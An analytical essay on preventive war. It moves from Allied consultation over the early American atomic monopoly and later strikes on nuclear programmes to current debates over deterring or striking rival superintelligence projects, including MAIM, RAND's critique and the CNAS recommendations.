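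Churchill was interested in confronting Stalin before the atomic monopoly began. In May 1945, within weeks of the German surrender, British planners studied an attack on Soviet forces in central Europe at his request, called Operation Unthinkable. It was to begin on 1 July and force Stalin to accept Western terms, above all on Poland. The planners thought 47 British and American divisions could take part and assumed the allies would rearm some German troops, but still expected the Red Army to outnumber them heavily. In June the British chiefs of staff told Churchill that the attack could not succeed quickly and would lead to a long war against heavy odds. Churchill then asked how to defend the British Isles if the Americans went home.

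In Operation Unthinkable, Britain was the dependent ally, because it could not have attacked without American troops. Exposure to Soviet retaliation did not stop a British leader from considering a first strike, but his officers rejected the idea on military grounds before the question of American consent could arise.

The countries of continental Western Europe had the most to lose from an American attack on the Soviet Union, because the Red Army would have occupied them first. They could influence Washington without objecting in public, since the United States was paying to rebuild them under the Marshall Plan and signed the North Atlantic Treaty in April 1949 to protect them.

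### Attlee in Washington

The clearest case of an ally trying to restrain Washington came fifteen months after the monopoly ended. On 30 November 1950, as Chinese armies drove American troops back in Korea, Truman said at a press conference that using the bomb was under consideration. Time's *An Airplane Named Cathay* reported that Europeans suddenly saw that a third world war was possible. Attlee's cabinet agreed that the decision to use the bomb could not be left to the United States alone, and Attlee flew to Washington on 3 December.

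The American brief for the talks recommended making no commitment that would restrict the United States, while stressing its wish to move in step with the British. Truman went further. *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)* (1950) records that on 7 December Truman told Attlee he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing. Truman replied that if a man's word was no good, writing it down did not make it any better.

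The next day, after a private talk, Truman and Attlee were ready to announce the promise. Acheson, now secretary of state, recalled that he and his colleagues were horrified, and they persuaded Truman to retreat. The communiqué published by the Truman Library (1950) records only his "desire to keep the Prime Minister at all times informed". When American officials asked the British to delete the spoken promise from their minutes, the British removed it from the copy they exchanged with the Americans but kept it in their own. Attlee told his cabinet that Truman had promised to consult Britain except in an extreme emergency, such as an atomic attack on the United States. Canada, which Attlee had wanted included, later faced the same argument over whether "inform" meant "consult", according to University of Toronto Libraries' *Truman-Attlee Discussions*.

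The visit probably did not prevent an atomic attack. The American brief blamed the press for creating the impression that Truman was considering using the bomb in China, and he had already clarified that he had not authorised its use. But the episode shows that allied alarm could bring a president close to giving up some of his freedom of action, and that his advisers would fight to preserve that freedom.

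Britain had more success on the narrower question of its own airfields. In January 1952 Truman and Churchill, again prime minister, declared that using the bases in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision" in light of the circumstances at the time. That June the National Security Council's staff study included governments "whose consent is required before their bases can be used" among those the president might have to approach before using atomic weapons.

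### What the allies prevented

There is little sign that allies stopped the United States from waging preventive war between 1945 and 1949. No ally is known to have refused a request to support one. If the Quebec clause had been holding Washington back, its end in January 1948 should have produced some new pressure to attack. Ofstie did recommend preventive war that April, but neither he nor anyone else seems to have said that the end of the clause had removed an obstacle. Allies mostly made preventive war harder, and Truman did not want one anyway.

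The British would have been a more serious obstacle to a president who wanted war. In 1948 his crews would have had to spend days preparing at RAF airfields, in full view of British officers. Attlee would then have had to choose between joining a war and ordering the Americans out. He might not have refused, because Britain needed American money and had already given up one veto under that pressure, but France and Italy had refused much smaller requests.

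In the summer of 1950, after the Korean War began, Truman let the air force store thirty plutonium bombs in England without their cores. This would have shortened the warning, because only the cores would still have had to cross the Atlantic.

### Whose consent an attack on an AI project would need

American bombers can fly from the United States to almost anywhere and back by refuelling in the air, and submarines can launch missiles from international waters. Washington could therefore hit a single Chinese data centre without asking an ally for an airfield. A longer campaign, or a defence against the Chinese response, would depend heavily on bases in Japan, South Korea and the Philippines. A 1960 exchange of notes requires the United States to hold "prior consultation" with Japan before launching combat operations from there, except in Japan's defence. Attlee's experience suggests that two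 governments can disagree widely about what consultation means.

Taiwan's position is the closest to Western Europe's in 1948. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and its main plants, in Taiwan, are within easy range of Chinese missiles. If an American strike led to a war over the island, American AI companies might lose their main source of chips, and the strike could set back the American project it was meant to protect. American-owned data centres in allied countries and the Gulf are also exposed, as Iran's drones showed in March.

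Other allies control parts of the supply chain that nobody could replace quickly. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest chip patterns. Japanese companies make much of the other equipment and many of the chemicals, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. In principle the Dutch, Japanese and South Korean governments could threaten to stop deliveries if Washington attacked, but an attack takes hours, and a shortage of new machines would take months to do harm.

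What happened to Britain's uranium is a reason to doubt that allied suppliers would try to restrain Washington. Suppliers that rely on the United States for protection tend to give way, and so far Washington has had more success using them against China than they have had restraining it. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan restricted sales of chipmaking machines to China after American pressure. Such controls slow a rival without violence, but they work only if allies cooperate. A government that cannot get this cooperation may find it easier to arrange an attack than an embargo.

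Cyberattack is the kind of attack that least needs allied consent, because an agency can prepare it at home, out of foreign officials' sight. It may still involve other countries, because attackers often route their operations through foreign servers and Chinese companies rent computing power in Southeast Asia. When the American military attacked the Islamic State's online propaganda in 2016, officials argued over whether to notify the allied countries that hosted some of the servers.

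Washington would have some reason to warn its allies before sabotaging a Chinese AI project, because they could then protect their networks against retaliation. But it would have a stronger reason to keep quiet, because a warning might leak and an ally might object. In 1950 and 1951 American officials resisted promising to consult allies, partly because a Soviet attack might leave no time to do so. That reason would not apply to sabotage, because Washington would choose the date and could allow time to consult.

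Some allied officials might still know about the attack beforehand. British and American intelligence agencies work closely together, and an understanding between them could commit a government before its ministers had discussed it, as the understanding between Spaatz and Tedder did. Other allies might learn of the attack only when China retaliated against a data centre on their soil.

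## What happened in later nuclear cases

The Soviet test of August 1949 ended the American monopoly, but the United States still had far more bombs and better bombers. Over the next five years, American officials debated a preventive attack on the Soviet Union more seriously than they had during the monopoly, and they formally rejected the idea at the end of 1954. Other governments have since watched rivals work towards nuclear weapons, and a few attacked. Their decisions help to separate the effects of conditions that were all present at once in the late 1940s.

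### A date for the Soviet threat

In October 1949, a few weeks after air force planes collected debris from the Soviet test, American intelligence agencies began to study how the Soviet bomb affected the chances of war. They could not agree, so the CIA's *Estimate of the Effects of the Soviet Possession of the Atomic Bomb* (1950) gave the agency's own view and attached objections from the State Department, the army, the navy and the air force, which also disagreed with one another.

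The CIA expected the Soviet Union to have about 100 Nagasaki-type bombs during 1953 and to reach 200 between mid-1954 and the end of 1955. The armed services estimated that 10 to 50 bombs on well-chosen targets would seriously hamper American mobilisation, that 50 to 125 would prevent an immediate atomic counter-offensive, and that 200 might knock the United States out of the war. The services' estimates counted bombs that reached their targets, and the CIA admitted that nobody had realistically estimated how many Soviet crews could get through.

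Advocates of preventive war now had an approximate date, which they had lacked during the monopoly. But the CIA found no firm basis for their assumption that Moscow meant to start a war with a stronger United States. It thought Soviet leaders would want to be nearly certain of achieving surprise and preventing retaliation before they attacked. On that reasoning, the sensible response was to protect the American bombers. The CIA also warned that Moscow might attack first if it believed a Western attack was coming, so open talk of preventive war could itself provoke a Soviet attack.

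### Nitze and Kenney

On 31 January 1950 Truman ordered a review of American strategy in the light of the Soviet bomb. Paul Nitze, who ran the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, led the drafting of the resulting National Security Council report, *NSC 68*, which Truman received on 7 April. *NSC 68* compared four courses: continuing as before, withdrawing to the Western Hemisphere, going to war, and rapidly building up the strength of the United States and its allies.

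NSC 68 took the case for preventive war seriously. Supporters of such a war argued that the Soviet Union was already at war with the West and was holding back its armies only because that suited it. Some added that free countries would probably never mobilise properly without a war. NSC 68 called this "a powerful argument in the light of history" and concluded that the free countries had to prove it wrong. It rejected a surprise attack for the same military and moral reasons as Truman's other advisers, but it supported pre-emption, with American forces ready to strike first if a Soviet attack was on its way.

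Three weeks later the air force's senior commanders held what Burr (2007) describes as a gloomy conference at a base in Puerto Rico. The head of air force intelligence, General Charles Cabell, complained that the CIA did not understand that Moscow was preparing for a military showdown. General John Montgomery of Strategic Air Command pointed out that to hit Soviet atomic forces first, his crews would need to know where those forces were before the war began, and they did not.

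On 29 April, two days after the conference ended, General George Kenney wrote his letter to Vandenberg on preventive war. He thought the United States could be sure of winning only if it took the offensive "as soon as possible" and hit the Soviet Union hard enough to keep it out of Western Europe. The Harmon committee had concluded a year earlier that atomic bombing could not do this. Burr doubts the letter had much influence, because Vandenberg had already removed Kenney from Strategic Air Command for running it badly.

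Nitze wanted to rebuild the shrinking American lead. His team thought that under current programmes the United States would be in grave danger by 1954, and they wanted to delay that date. The country was spending about 6 per cent of its national output on its armed forces, against 14 per cent in the much poorer Soviet Union, so it could spend much more. According to *NSC-68*, a chapter in the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*, Nitze had about $50 billion a year in mind but left the figure out of his paper because officials would not have agreed to it. Truman approved the paper only after the Korean War began, and the defence budget then roughly tripled.

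In Fearon's model, a declining state can only fight or concede, but Nitze proposed to reverse the decline. A country with a larger economy than its rival can often do this, and doing so is usually better than going to war.

The build-up could also serve a more aggressive policy. Trachtenberg (1999), in *Making Grand Strategy*, argues that historians misread NSC 68 as defensive, and that its aim was to build enough military power to push the Soviet Union back without firing a shot. Trachtenberg had earlier described the American nuclear lead as a wasting asset, one that loses value over time. For people who saw it that way, a larger lead was worth having only if the United States used it, and it never did. Rearmament took two years to change the military balance, and by then Truman was about to leave office. Nitze complained in January 1953 that the United States was becoming a kind of hedgehog,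 unattractive to attack but not very worrying to its neighbours.

### Eisenhower's question

The American stockpile passed a thousand bombs in 1953, Eisenhower's first year as president. That August the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device. A few weeks later Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that if the Soviets refused honest international control, the United States would have to be ready at every moment to do them more damage than they could do in return. He thought the cost of staying ready indefinitely would drive the country to war or to some form of dictatorship. Americans would then have to consider whether their duty to future generations required them "to initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate".

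Eisenhower wanted to avoid the future he was describing, and within days he had the idea that both powers could contribute bomb material to an international pool for peaceful use. He presented this plan, Atoms for Peace, to the United Nations that December. His question still matters because it adds a motive for war that Fearon's model leaves out by assuming that peace costs nothing to maintain. Eisenhower feared that deterrence might become unaffordable, which would make war more attractive even if the rival stopped gaining ground.

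In May 1954 a study group under the Joint Chiefs asked Eisenhower to consider deliberately bringing on a war before the Soviet hydrogen bomb became a serious menace. No surviving paper from the monopoly years contains a comparable request to Truman. Matthew Ridgway, the army chief of staff, objected that this would violate the principles on which the country was founded, and the proposal was not adopted. In August Eisenhower told reporters that a preventive war was impossible because it would leave cities in ruins and thousands of people dead.

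The formal rejection of preventive war came at the end of the year in NSC 5440, a draft statement of policy by the planning staff of the National Security Council (1954). The staff expected the Soviet Union to be able to strike a crippling blow at the United States within about five years. They saw only two ways of stopping this, an agreement or large-scale military action, and they called military action unacceptable to the United States and its main allies. Later in the draft, they wrote that both "must reject the concept of preventive war or acts intended to provoke war".

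When the National Security Council (1954) discussed the draft on 21 December, Dulles remarked that "of course we have ruled out preventive war". The Joint Chiefs still wanted a more forceful policy while the United States was ahead. Dulles answered that trying to detach China and Eastern Europe from Moscow would probably cause a general war. Even if it succeeded without one, it would break up the Western alliance and leave the Soviet nuclear arsenal untouched. He made the same objection to an ultimatum threatening war if Moscow tried to take another free country. Treasury Secretary George Humphrey agreed that preventive war was "obviously out". Both men were mainly concerned about general war and the loss of allies, who had mattered much less in the decisions of 1945–49.

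### Why interest peaked late

Support for a preventive attack on the Soviet Union was strongest after 1949, even though an attack in 1948 would have met no atomic reply. One reason is that most American officials had thought they had plenty of time. Another is that the country had few bombs at first. The stockpile reached about 300 in 1950 and kept growing fast, so the United States became able to devastate the Soviet Union only when the Soviets were beginning to be able to hit back.

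The Soviet buildup that officials feared most was also still to come. A handful of Soviet bombs did not change the balance much, but 200 might, and the CIA expected the Soviets to have that many in 1954 or 1955. By Fearon's arithmetic, a declining state has reason to strike only just before its rival's leap. The 1950 estimates put that moment in 1953 or early 1954, when Eisenhower asked his question and the study group made its proposal. The Korean War and the hydrogen bomb also made those years alarming, so the match in timing is suggestive but not proof.

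The arithmetic explains when the debate happened better than how it ended. By 1953 the expected damage from a war had risen, since Soviet bombers could reach Western Europe and some could perhaps reach the United States. The United States could also keep restoring its lead. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) describes how, for about fifteen years after the monopoly ended, the United States worked to have far more deliverable weapons than anyone else. It kept seeking better weapons even after it accepted equal numbers.

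Kennedy seems to have accepted only in 1963 that the window had closed. That August, a secret National Security Council committee reported on several hypothetical nuclear wars between 1964 and 1968. One side struck first in each war, and both countries suffered very severe damage in every case. Burr quotes Kennedy as concluding that "preemption was not possible for us". The window had taken fourteen years to close, and in that time no American president faced a particular day on which he had to use the advantage or lose it.

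### China before and after its first test

By the end of the 1950s the National Security Council had rejected preventive attacks on Chinese as well as Soviet military power. Kennedy nevertheless considered attacking China's nuclear plants the same year he gave up on pre-emption against the Soviet Union. The table lists the main cases of attack or serious threat that followed.

| Date | Who attacked or considered it | Target | Target had the bomb? | Result |
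|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963–64 | United States | China | Not until October 1964 | No attack |
| 1969 | Soviet Union | China | Yes, a small arsenal | Threats, then talks |
| 1981 | Israel | Iraq | No | One reactor destroyed |
| 2007 | Israel | Syria | No | One reactor destroyed |
| 2025 | Israel and the United States | Iran | No | Plants badly damaged |
| 2026 | United States | Iran | No | Iranian attacks in the Gulf |

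In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sound out Khrushchev about stopping China's nuclear programme, either by Soviet action or by American action that Moscow would tolerate. Khrushchev was not interested. American intelligence was far better than in 1949, because spy planes and satellites had photographed the main Chinese plants, but analysts still expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium when it in fact used uranium.

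In April 1964 Robert Johnson of the State Department's planning staff examined whether the United States or Taiwan could destroy China's nuclear plants. China had no bomb and no means of hitting American cities, but, in Burr's summary, Johnson objected that an attack might start a wider war that drew in the Soviet Union, and that even secretly dropping a small team by air might lead Beijing to attack Taiwan. Johnson thought covert action would be more feasible if China had first committed some major aggression. In September President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and on 16 October China tested its bomb.

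The decision not to attack China's nuclear program did the United States much less harm than Kennedy had feared. China tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967 but did not become noticeably more reckless, and in 1972 Richard Nixon went to Beijing to improve relations. Officials in 1964 could not have counted on this outcome, but it shows that a rival's success does not always bring disaster.

The Soviet Union came closer to attacking a state that already had nuclear weapons. Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri river in March 1969. That August a Soviet diplomat, Boris Davydov, asked an American official over lunch in Washington what the United States would do if Moscow destroyed China's nuclear plants. China by then had perhaps a few dozen bombs and few means of delivering them, while the Soviet Union had thousands of bombs. Soviet engineers had helped design some of the Chinese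 plants in the 1950s, so Moscow knew where they were.

Moscow did not attack, and historians still disagree about whether it was bluffing. The American government made it known that a wider war would deeply concern it. Chinese leaders took the threat seriously enough to leave Beijing that October, by which time they had also agreed to talks about the border. The threat may therefore have helped bring about the talks, but it did not achieve the aim of a preventive war, since China kept its plants and went on building bombs. China's very small arsenal, together with its huge army across a long frontier, seems to have been enough to make the much stronger Soviet Union hesitate.

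### Iraq and Syria

Israel's target in 1981 was much easier. France had built Iraq a research reactor, Osirak, at a publicly known site outside Baghdad. On 7 June eight Israeli F-16s destroyed it before its operators had loaded the fuel. Iraq was at war with Iran, had no border with Israel and could do little in response.

The raid destroyed the reactor, but its effect on Iraq's nuclear ambitions is disputed. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who used Iraqi sources, argues that Saddam Hussein's interest in a bomb was unfocused before the attack and that he launched a determined secret programme afterwards. Iraqi scientists turned to enriching uranium at hidden sites, where Israel could not see much of the work. The United States and its allies missed much of it when they bombed Iraq in 1991, and inspectors found it only after the war. Defenders of the raid reply that without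 it Iraq might have had plutonium when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. They may be right, though experts doubt that the reactor was well suited to making plutonium.

Syria built its reactor in secret, and Israel found it late. Early in 2007 Israeli agents copied photographs of its interior from a Syrian official's computer. American intelligence agencies were confident that the building was a reactor but much less confident that it was part of a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. President George W. Bush, who had invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because of intelligence that turned out to be wrong, declined to bomb the reactor. Israel bombed it on 6 September.

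Syria could have retaliated with missiles, some of which could carry chemical weapons. Israel said nothing in public, which allowed President Bashar al-Assad to deny that anything important had happened, and he did not respond. Syria is not known to have rebuilt the reactor, but civil war broke out there in 2011, so nobody can tell whether Assad would have tried again in peacetime. This is the clearest success among the strikes, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The target was a single building, Syria had relied on North Korean expertise, Israel had good photographs, and Assad preferred to keep quiet.

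### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Like Syria, Iran had no bomb, but its programme had none of Syria's other weaknesses. Iranian scientists ran it and had spread it over several sites, including Fordo, deep inside a mountain. But outsiders knew more about it than about any of the other targets. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations nuclear watchdog, were still visiting the enrichment plants when Israel attacked on 13 June 2025. The agency estimated Iran's highly enriched uranium at 440.9 kilograms, according to TRT World. If enriched further, that would be enough for about ten bombs.

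In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites and killed several leading scientists. On 22 June American bombers dropped fourteen of the largest conventional bombs on Fordo and Natanz, the main enrichment plant. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and some at an American base in Qatar, and the fighting stopped after twelve days. The Pentagon later estimated that the strikes had set the programme back one to two years.

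The strikes also left the attackers with less information about Iran's nuclear program. SpaceWar reported that inspectors could visit other sites but not Fordo or Natanz, and the IAEA told its members that it had "lost continuity of knowledge" about the uranium Iran had declared at the damaged plants. European governments restored United Nations sanctions partly because Iran would not clarify what had happened to the stockpile, according to NDTV's *UN Watchdog Unable To Verify Iran's Near Weapons-Grade Uranium Stock In Months*. In November the Associated Press' *UN watchdog hasn’t been able to verify Iran’s stockpile* (2025) reported that the agency still could not check it. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that the agency's board passed a resolution demanding cooperation later that month, and that Iran responded by cancelling an agreement on how inspections at the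 bombed sites would resume.

All Israel News describes a later, bleaker confidential report in which the agency could not give the size, composition or whereabouts of the enriched uranium, or determine whether Iran had stopped enriching. The United States attacked Iran again in early 2026, in Operation Epic Fury. Bombing can wreck centrifuge halls, but the second campaign's effect on the nuclear programme is hard to measure because inspectors had already lost track of the stockpile.

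The 2025 attack left outsiders knowing less about Iran's programme, so by Debs and Monteiro's reasoning it may have made a further attack more likely. An AI project that lost its main data centre would present the same problem, because its owner would have strong reason to hide the model weights and the remaining chips.

### The quantitative studies

Because a single case can be read in more than one way, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps looked for patterns across many. Their 2010 paper, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, examined pairs of countries year by year from 1941 to 2000, using every case they could find in which one country attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the other's nuclear facilities. This was more likely when the two countries had fought each other before, when the country seeking the bomb was highly autocratic, or when the two had very different foreign-policy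 interests. The paper also concluded that governments will accept serious consequences to attack a programme they find threatening enough.

The result is plausible, but the evidence behind it is thin. Most of the actual attacks in those years were on Germany, Iraq and Iran, so many of the observations come from the same few conflicts. Evidence that a state seriously considered an attack is also easier to find in countries that open their archives, which probably makes the United States look more inclined to attack than its rivals. The study rightly includes cases in which nothing happened, since looking only at bombings would leave out the states that held back.

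On these three measures, the risk of an attack between the United States and China is high. They fought in Korea, China is an autocracy, and their interests clash over Taiwan and many other issues. But Fuhrmann and Kreps studied attacks on countries without nuclear weapons, so their estimates are a poor guide to whether a state would attack a nuclear-armed power.

Rachel Whitlark's *All Options on the Table* (2021) argues that whether a state considers force depends greatly on its leader, because leaders come to office with their own beliefs about how dangerous the spread of nuclear weapons is and whether a particular enemy can be deterred. Her comparison of Kennedy and Johnson supports this well. They faced the same Chinese nuclear programme with many of the same advisers, but Kennedy was alarmed by it and Johnson much less so. The comparison is imperfect because Johnson was also facing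 an election, a growing war in Vietnam and a Chinese test that was only months away.

Bush's decisions show that a leader's beliefs about nuclear weapons do not fully explain whether he attacks. Bush went to war in 2003 over weapons that Iraq did not have, but in 2007 he refused to bomb a real reactor in Syria. He probably feared such weapons about as much as before, but he trusted intelligence less. Leaders' beliefs about superintelligence are new and may change quickly, so an adviser with a persuasive estimate could have more influence than Kenney had.

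### Where a US–Chinese rivalry belongs

Outside wars already under way, governments have bombed nuclear plants only in Iraq, Syria and Iran, which had no nuclear weapons and were much weaker in the air than their attackers. Governments have also considered attacking the programmes of nuclear-armed great powers, as the United States did in 1950–54 and the Soviet Union did in 1969, but have held back each time. The United States and China can both reach the other's cities with nuclear weapons, so an attack by either on an AI project in the other's homeland would resemble the cases in which governments held back. An American data centre in the Gulf is not on a nuclear power's soil, which makes it more like the plants that states have bombed.

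The record suggests such an attack is unlikely, but it includes very few cases. No potential attacker in these cases expected its rival to gain something that would make the attacker's nuclear weapons useless. China's small arsenal in 1969 could hurt the Soviet Union but could not disarm it, so Moscow had a weaker motive than a government would have if it feared losing its deterrent to a rival's AI.

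Nuclear weapons also protect a country less once a war has begun. In June 2025 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, smuggled drones into Russia and used them to destroy some of the bombers that would carry Russia's nuclear weapons. A data centre might well become a target in a war over Taiwan that started for other reasons.

States have used sabotage, but not preventive bombing, against a nuclear-armed rival. In the early 1980s, according to Gus Weiss, a White House official who proposed the scheme, the CIA passed defective computer chips and turbine designs to Soviet agents who were stealing Western technology. Some of them went into Soviet equipment. The Soviet Union was then at the height of its nuclear strength, but it could hardly have started a war over faulty goods it had stolen. Around 2010 the computer worm Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel,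 wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them within months.

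## Proposals to threaten or strike AI projects, and the replies

Governments have sabotaged nuclear-armed rivals but have refrained from bombing their weapons plants. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a system of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), based on that willingness to sabotage. Each great power would threaten to disable any rival project that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, and because every power would expect this, none would make such a bid.

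Hendrycks and colleagues were arguing partly against a proposal by the U.S.–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, for a Manhattan Project to build superintelligence. They thought satellites would easily find such a project's desert compound, and that China would not wait for the project to succeed.

### The argument for MAIM

The argument begins with the fear that a state racing to superintelligence would endanger its rivals, either by keeping control of the system and dictating to them or by losing control of a system that could then harm everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the danger to come quickly, through an "intelligence recursion" in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of one system, each working about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Even if research overall sped up only tenfold, a decade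 of progress would take a year.

They next claim that attacking such a project is much easier than protecting it. Spies can read a company's internal messages, insiders can tamper with data or weights, and hackers can attack cooling systems and power plants. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. Hendrycks and colleagues think governments will probably not need to bomb anything.

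If both claims are true, a government can expect rivals to cripple its project before it is finished, so it has little reason to start. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the AI powers are already in this situation. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, therefore treats much of their argument as a forecast that great powers will fear a rival's superintelligence and use force to prevent it. But deterrence works only if the threat of attack makes an attack unnecessary, in which case the forecast that states will use force would be wrong.

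The doctrine also depends on conditions that do not exist yet. Each side has to see enough of the other's work to know when to act. Both have to understand the same ladder of escalation, which rises from espionage to hidden sabotage, open cyberattack, strikes on data centres and then wider hostilities, so that neither mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues would keep advanced chips away from reckless regimes and build large data centres far from cities. They would also have states agree not to fortify their AI projects, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences.

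### What the critics say

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND wrote an early critique. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates it and then offers an alternative. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later published a response to critics, though the 2025 paper already answers several of the objections.

A small calculation shows what the threat has to accomplish. Suppose a government values sole possession of superintelligence at 10 and would lose L if its rivals crippled the project, which it expects them to manage with probability q. Bidding for dominance is then worth:

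(1 − q) × 10 − q × L

If holding back is worth 0, the government holds back only when q is above 10/(10 + L). If the only penalty is a ruined training run, say L = 2, the rivals must succeed more than 83 per cent of the time. If they would also attack its economy or its bases, say L = 40, a success rate above 20 per cent is enough. The mild threat is easy to believe, but a government may doubt that its rivals would dare to carry out the severe one against a nuclear power.

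This assumes that holding back is safe. If the government expects that holding back would let the rival win the race, and values that outcome at −5, it will go ahead even if it is certain to lose the training run, since that loss is only −2. The threat therefore has to come with some assurance that the rival will hold back too.

The objection from Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr amounts to lowering q. A state that can finish its project before it is attacked will then be strong enough to prevent the attack, so the threat encourages speed. It also encourages secrecy. Hendrycks and colleagues think most AI companies are easy to spy on, and that keeping out a superpower's spies could take years and would drive away the foreign researchers on whom American laboratories depend. They are probably right about current security, but a government that took the threat seriously would have a new reason to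 accept the long effort and the loss of researchers.

The RAND critics also see no obvious point at which to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues place the danger at fully autonomous AI research, as distinct from the AI-assisted research that companies already do. That definition is clear enough, but a company could cross the line by gradually giving its systems more of the work, with no sign visible from outside. Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, located the danger in the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, and that the result might be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

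Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections to reduce the ambiguity. An AI system could examine a rival's code on site and report only whether it complied with an agreement, so the owner would not have to show its secrets to foreign inspectors. They call this idea speculative. They also recommend sabotage that is hard to notice, pointing out that training runs often go wrong unpredictably, so an attack could pass for an accident. This is the weakest part of the design, because a government whose training run failed by accident might blame its rival, and a government that never noticed the sabotage would not learn of the threat meant to deter it.

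RAND also objects that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. That is a good argument against trying to destroy a country's AI industry, but Hendrycks and colleagues want to stop particular projects, preferably by cyberattack. They add that a state could threaten things that have nothing to do with AI. Such a threat raises L a great deal, but it is a threat of ordinary war and carries the usual risk that the other side will fight.

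Mazarr also doubts the fear behind the argument, that superintelligence will give one state absolute power at a single moment. He expects it to emerge from many small steps and to arrive much sooner in some fields than in others. Some subjects, such as biology and strategic decision-making, may be too complicated for even a very intelligent system to master quickly. If he is right, power would shift too slowly to give a declining state a reason to fight under Fearon's model. The pace is a forecast, however, and Mazarr accepts that leaders who believed in a sudden leap might act on that belief. He finds little sign of such a belief so far. American officials assume that they will stay ahead, and most reports describe Chinese experts as expecting a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as building the best model.

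The two camps draw opposite lessons from the Cold War. Hendrycks and colleagues think that exposed AI projects keep the peace, so fortifying them is dangerous. Mazarr replies that nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, which made striking first pointless, whereas MAIM makes first strikes a policy. Nuclear deterrence in fact combined exposed cities with protected missiles, and an AI project resembles both. Its owner fears losing it, as he would a city. But as the project nears success it becomes more like a missile, because it may soon give him the power to disarm his rival, which makes it a tempting target if he leaves it exposed.

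### What CNAS recommended

Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, wrote *Superpowers and AGI* for CNAS. Most of its nine recommendations are undramatic. The paper recommends that Washington balance its near-term and long-term bets on AI, keep American technology from helping China's developers, open diplomatic channels, track progress, and cushion the social effects of AGI. It also recommends limiting authoritarian digital infrastructure abroad and offering other countries democratic alternatives.

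The remaining two concern action against a Chinese project. One is the scenario exercise on "when and how the United States might intervene" against it. The other reads, "Prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first." Neither recommends bombing, and the executive summary does not mention bombing. The headline of Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, goes further than the CNAS summary.

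Stokes himself raised the subject of bombing, and evidently included it among the possibilities an exercise should cover. Wilkins quotes him as writing that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions" and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, on a French technology site, quotes his judgement that strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

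At an online event on 3 September he was more specific, saying that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, up to strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI. They would also have to choose the targets and weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, called it the height of recklessness to bomb data centres because of what somebody might do with them later.

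An exercise of this kind could well make officials more cautious. The Harmon committee's estimates of what atomic bombing would achieve were discouraging, and nobody could have known that without making them. But CNAS published its advice, and Chinese readers could not be sure that officials who acted on it would stop at an exercise.

Hu Xijin, the former editor of the nationalist Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, responded on 5 September. According to *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026), on the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞, Hu wrote that China should treat an attack on its data centres as a declaration of war and hit American bases and data centres in Asia and the Pacific, as well as targets in the United States. He also wanted China to keep strengthening its nuclear forces. He said he was not hoping for war, and that only the prospect of very severe consequences would deter Washington.

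An article from the Chinese site Guancha, republished by China.com as *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心*, noted that a think tank's report is not American policy. But it complained that open discussion of bombing China poisons the atmosphere, and said that competition in technology is no reason for war.

Neither Hu nor the website speaks for the Chinese government, so their reactions are weak evidence of what Beijing would do. They do show how hard it would be to agree on a ladder of escalation, since Hendrycks and colleagues put strikes on data centres one step below wider hostilities and Hu does not recognise that step. Both Chinese responses focused on bombing, which fits Stokes's view that a cyberattack might be less provocative.

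### Removing the reasons to strike

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, trace the trouble to the belief that whoever reaches AGI first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose that the United States, rather than trying to win the race or slow it, make its AI industry resilient enough to survive attacks and develop counters to whatever AI-enabled weapons an adversary produces, so that the country could ride out the transition however it went.

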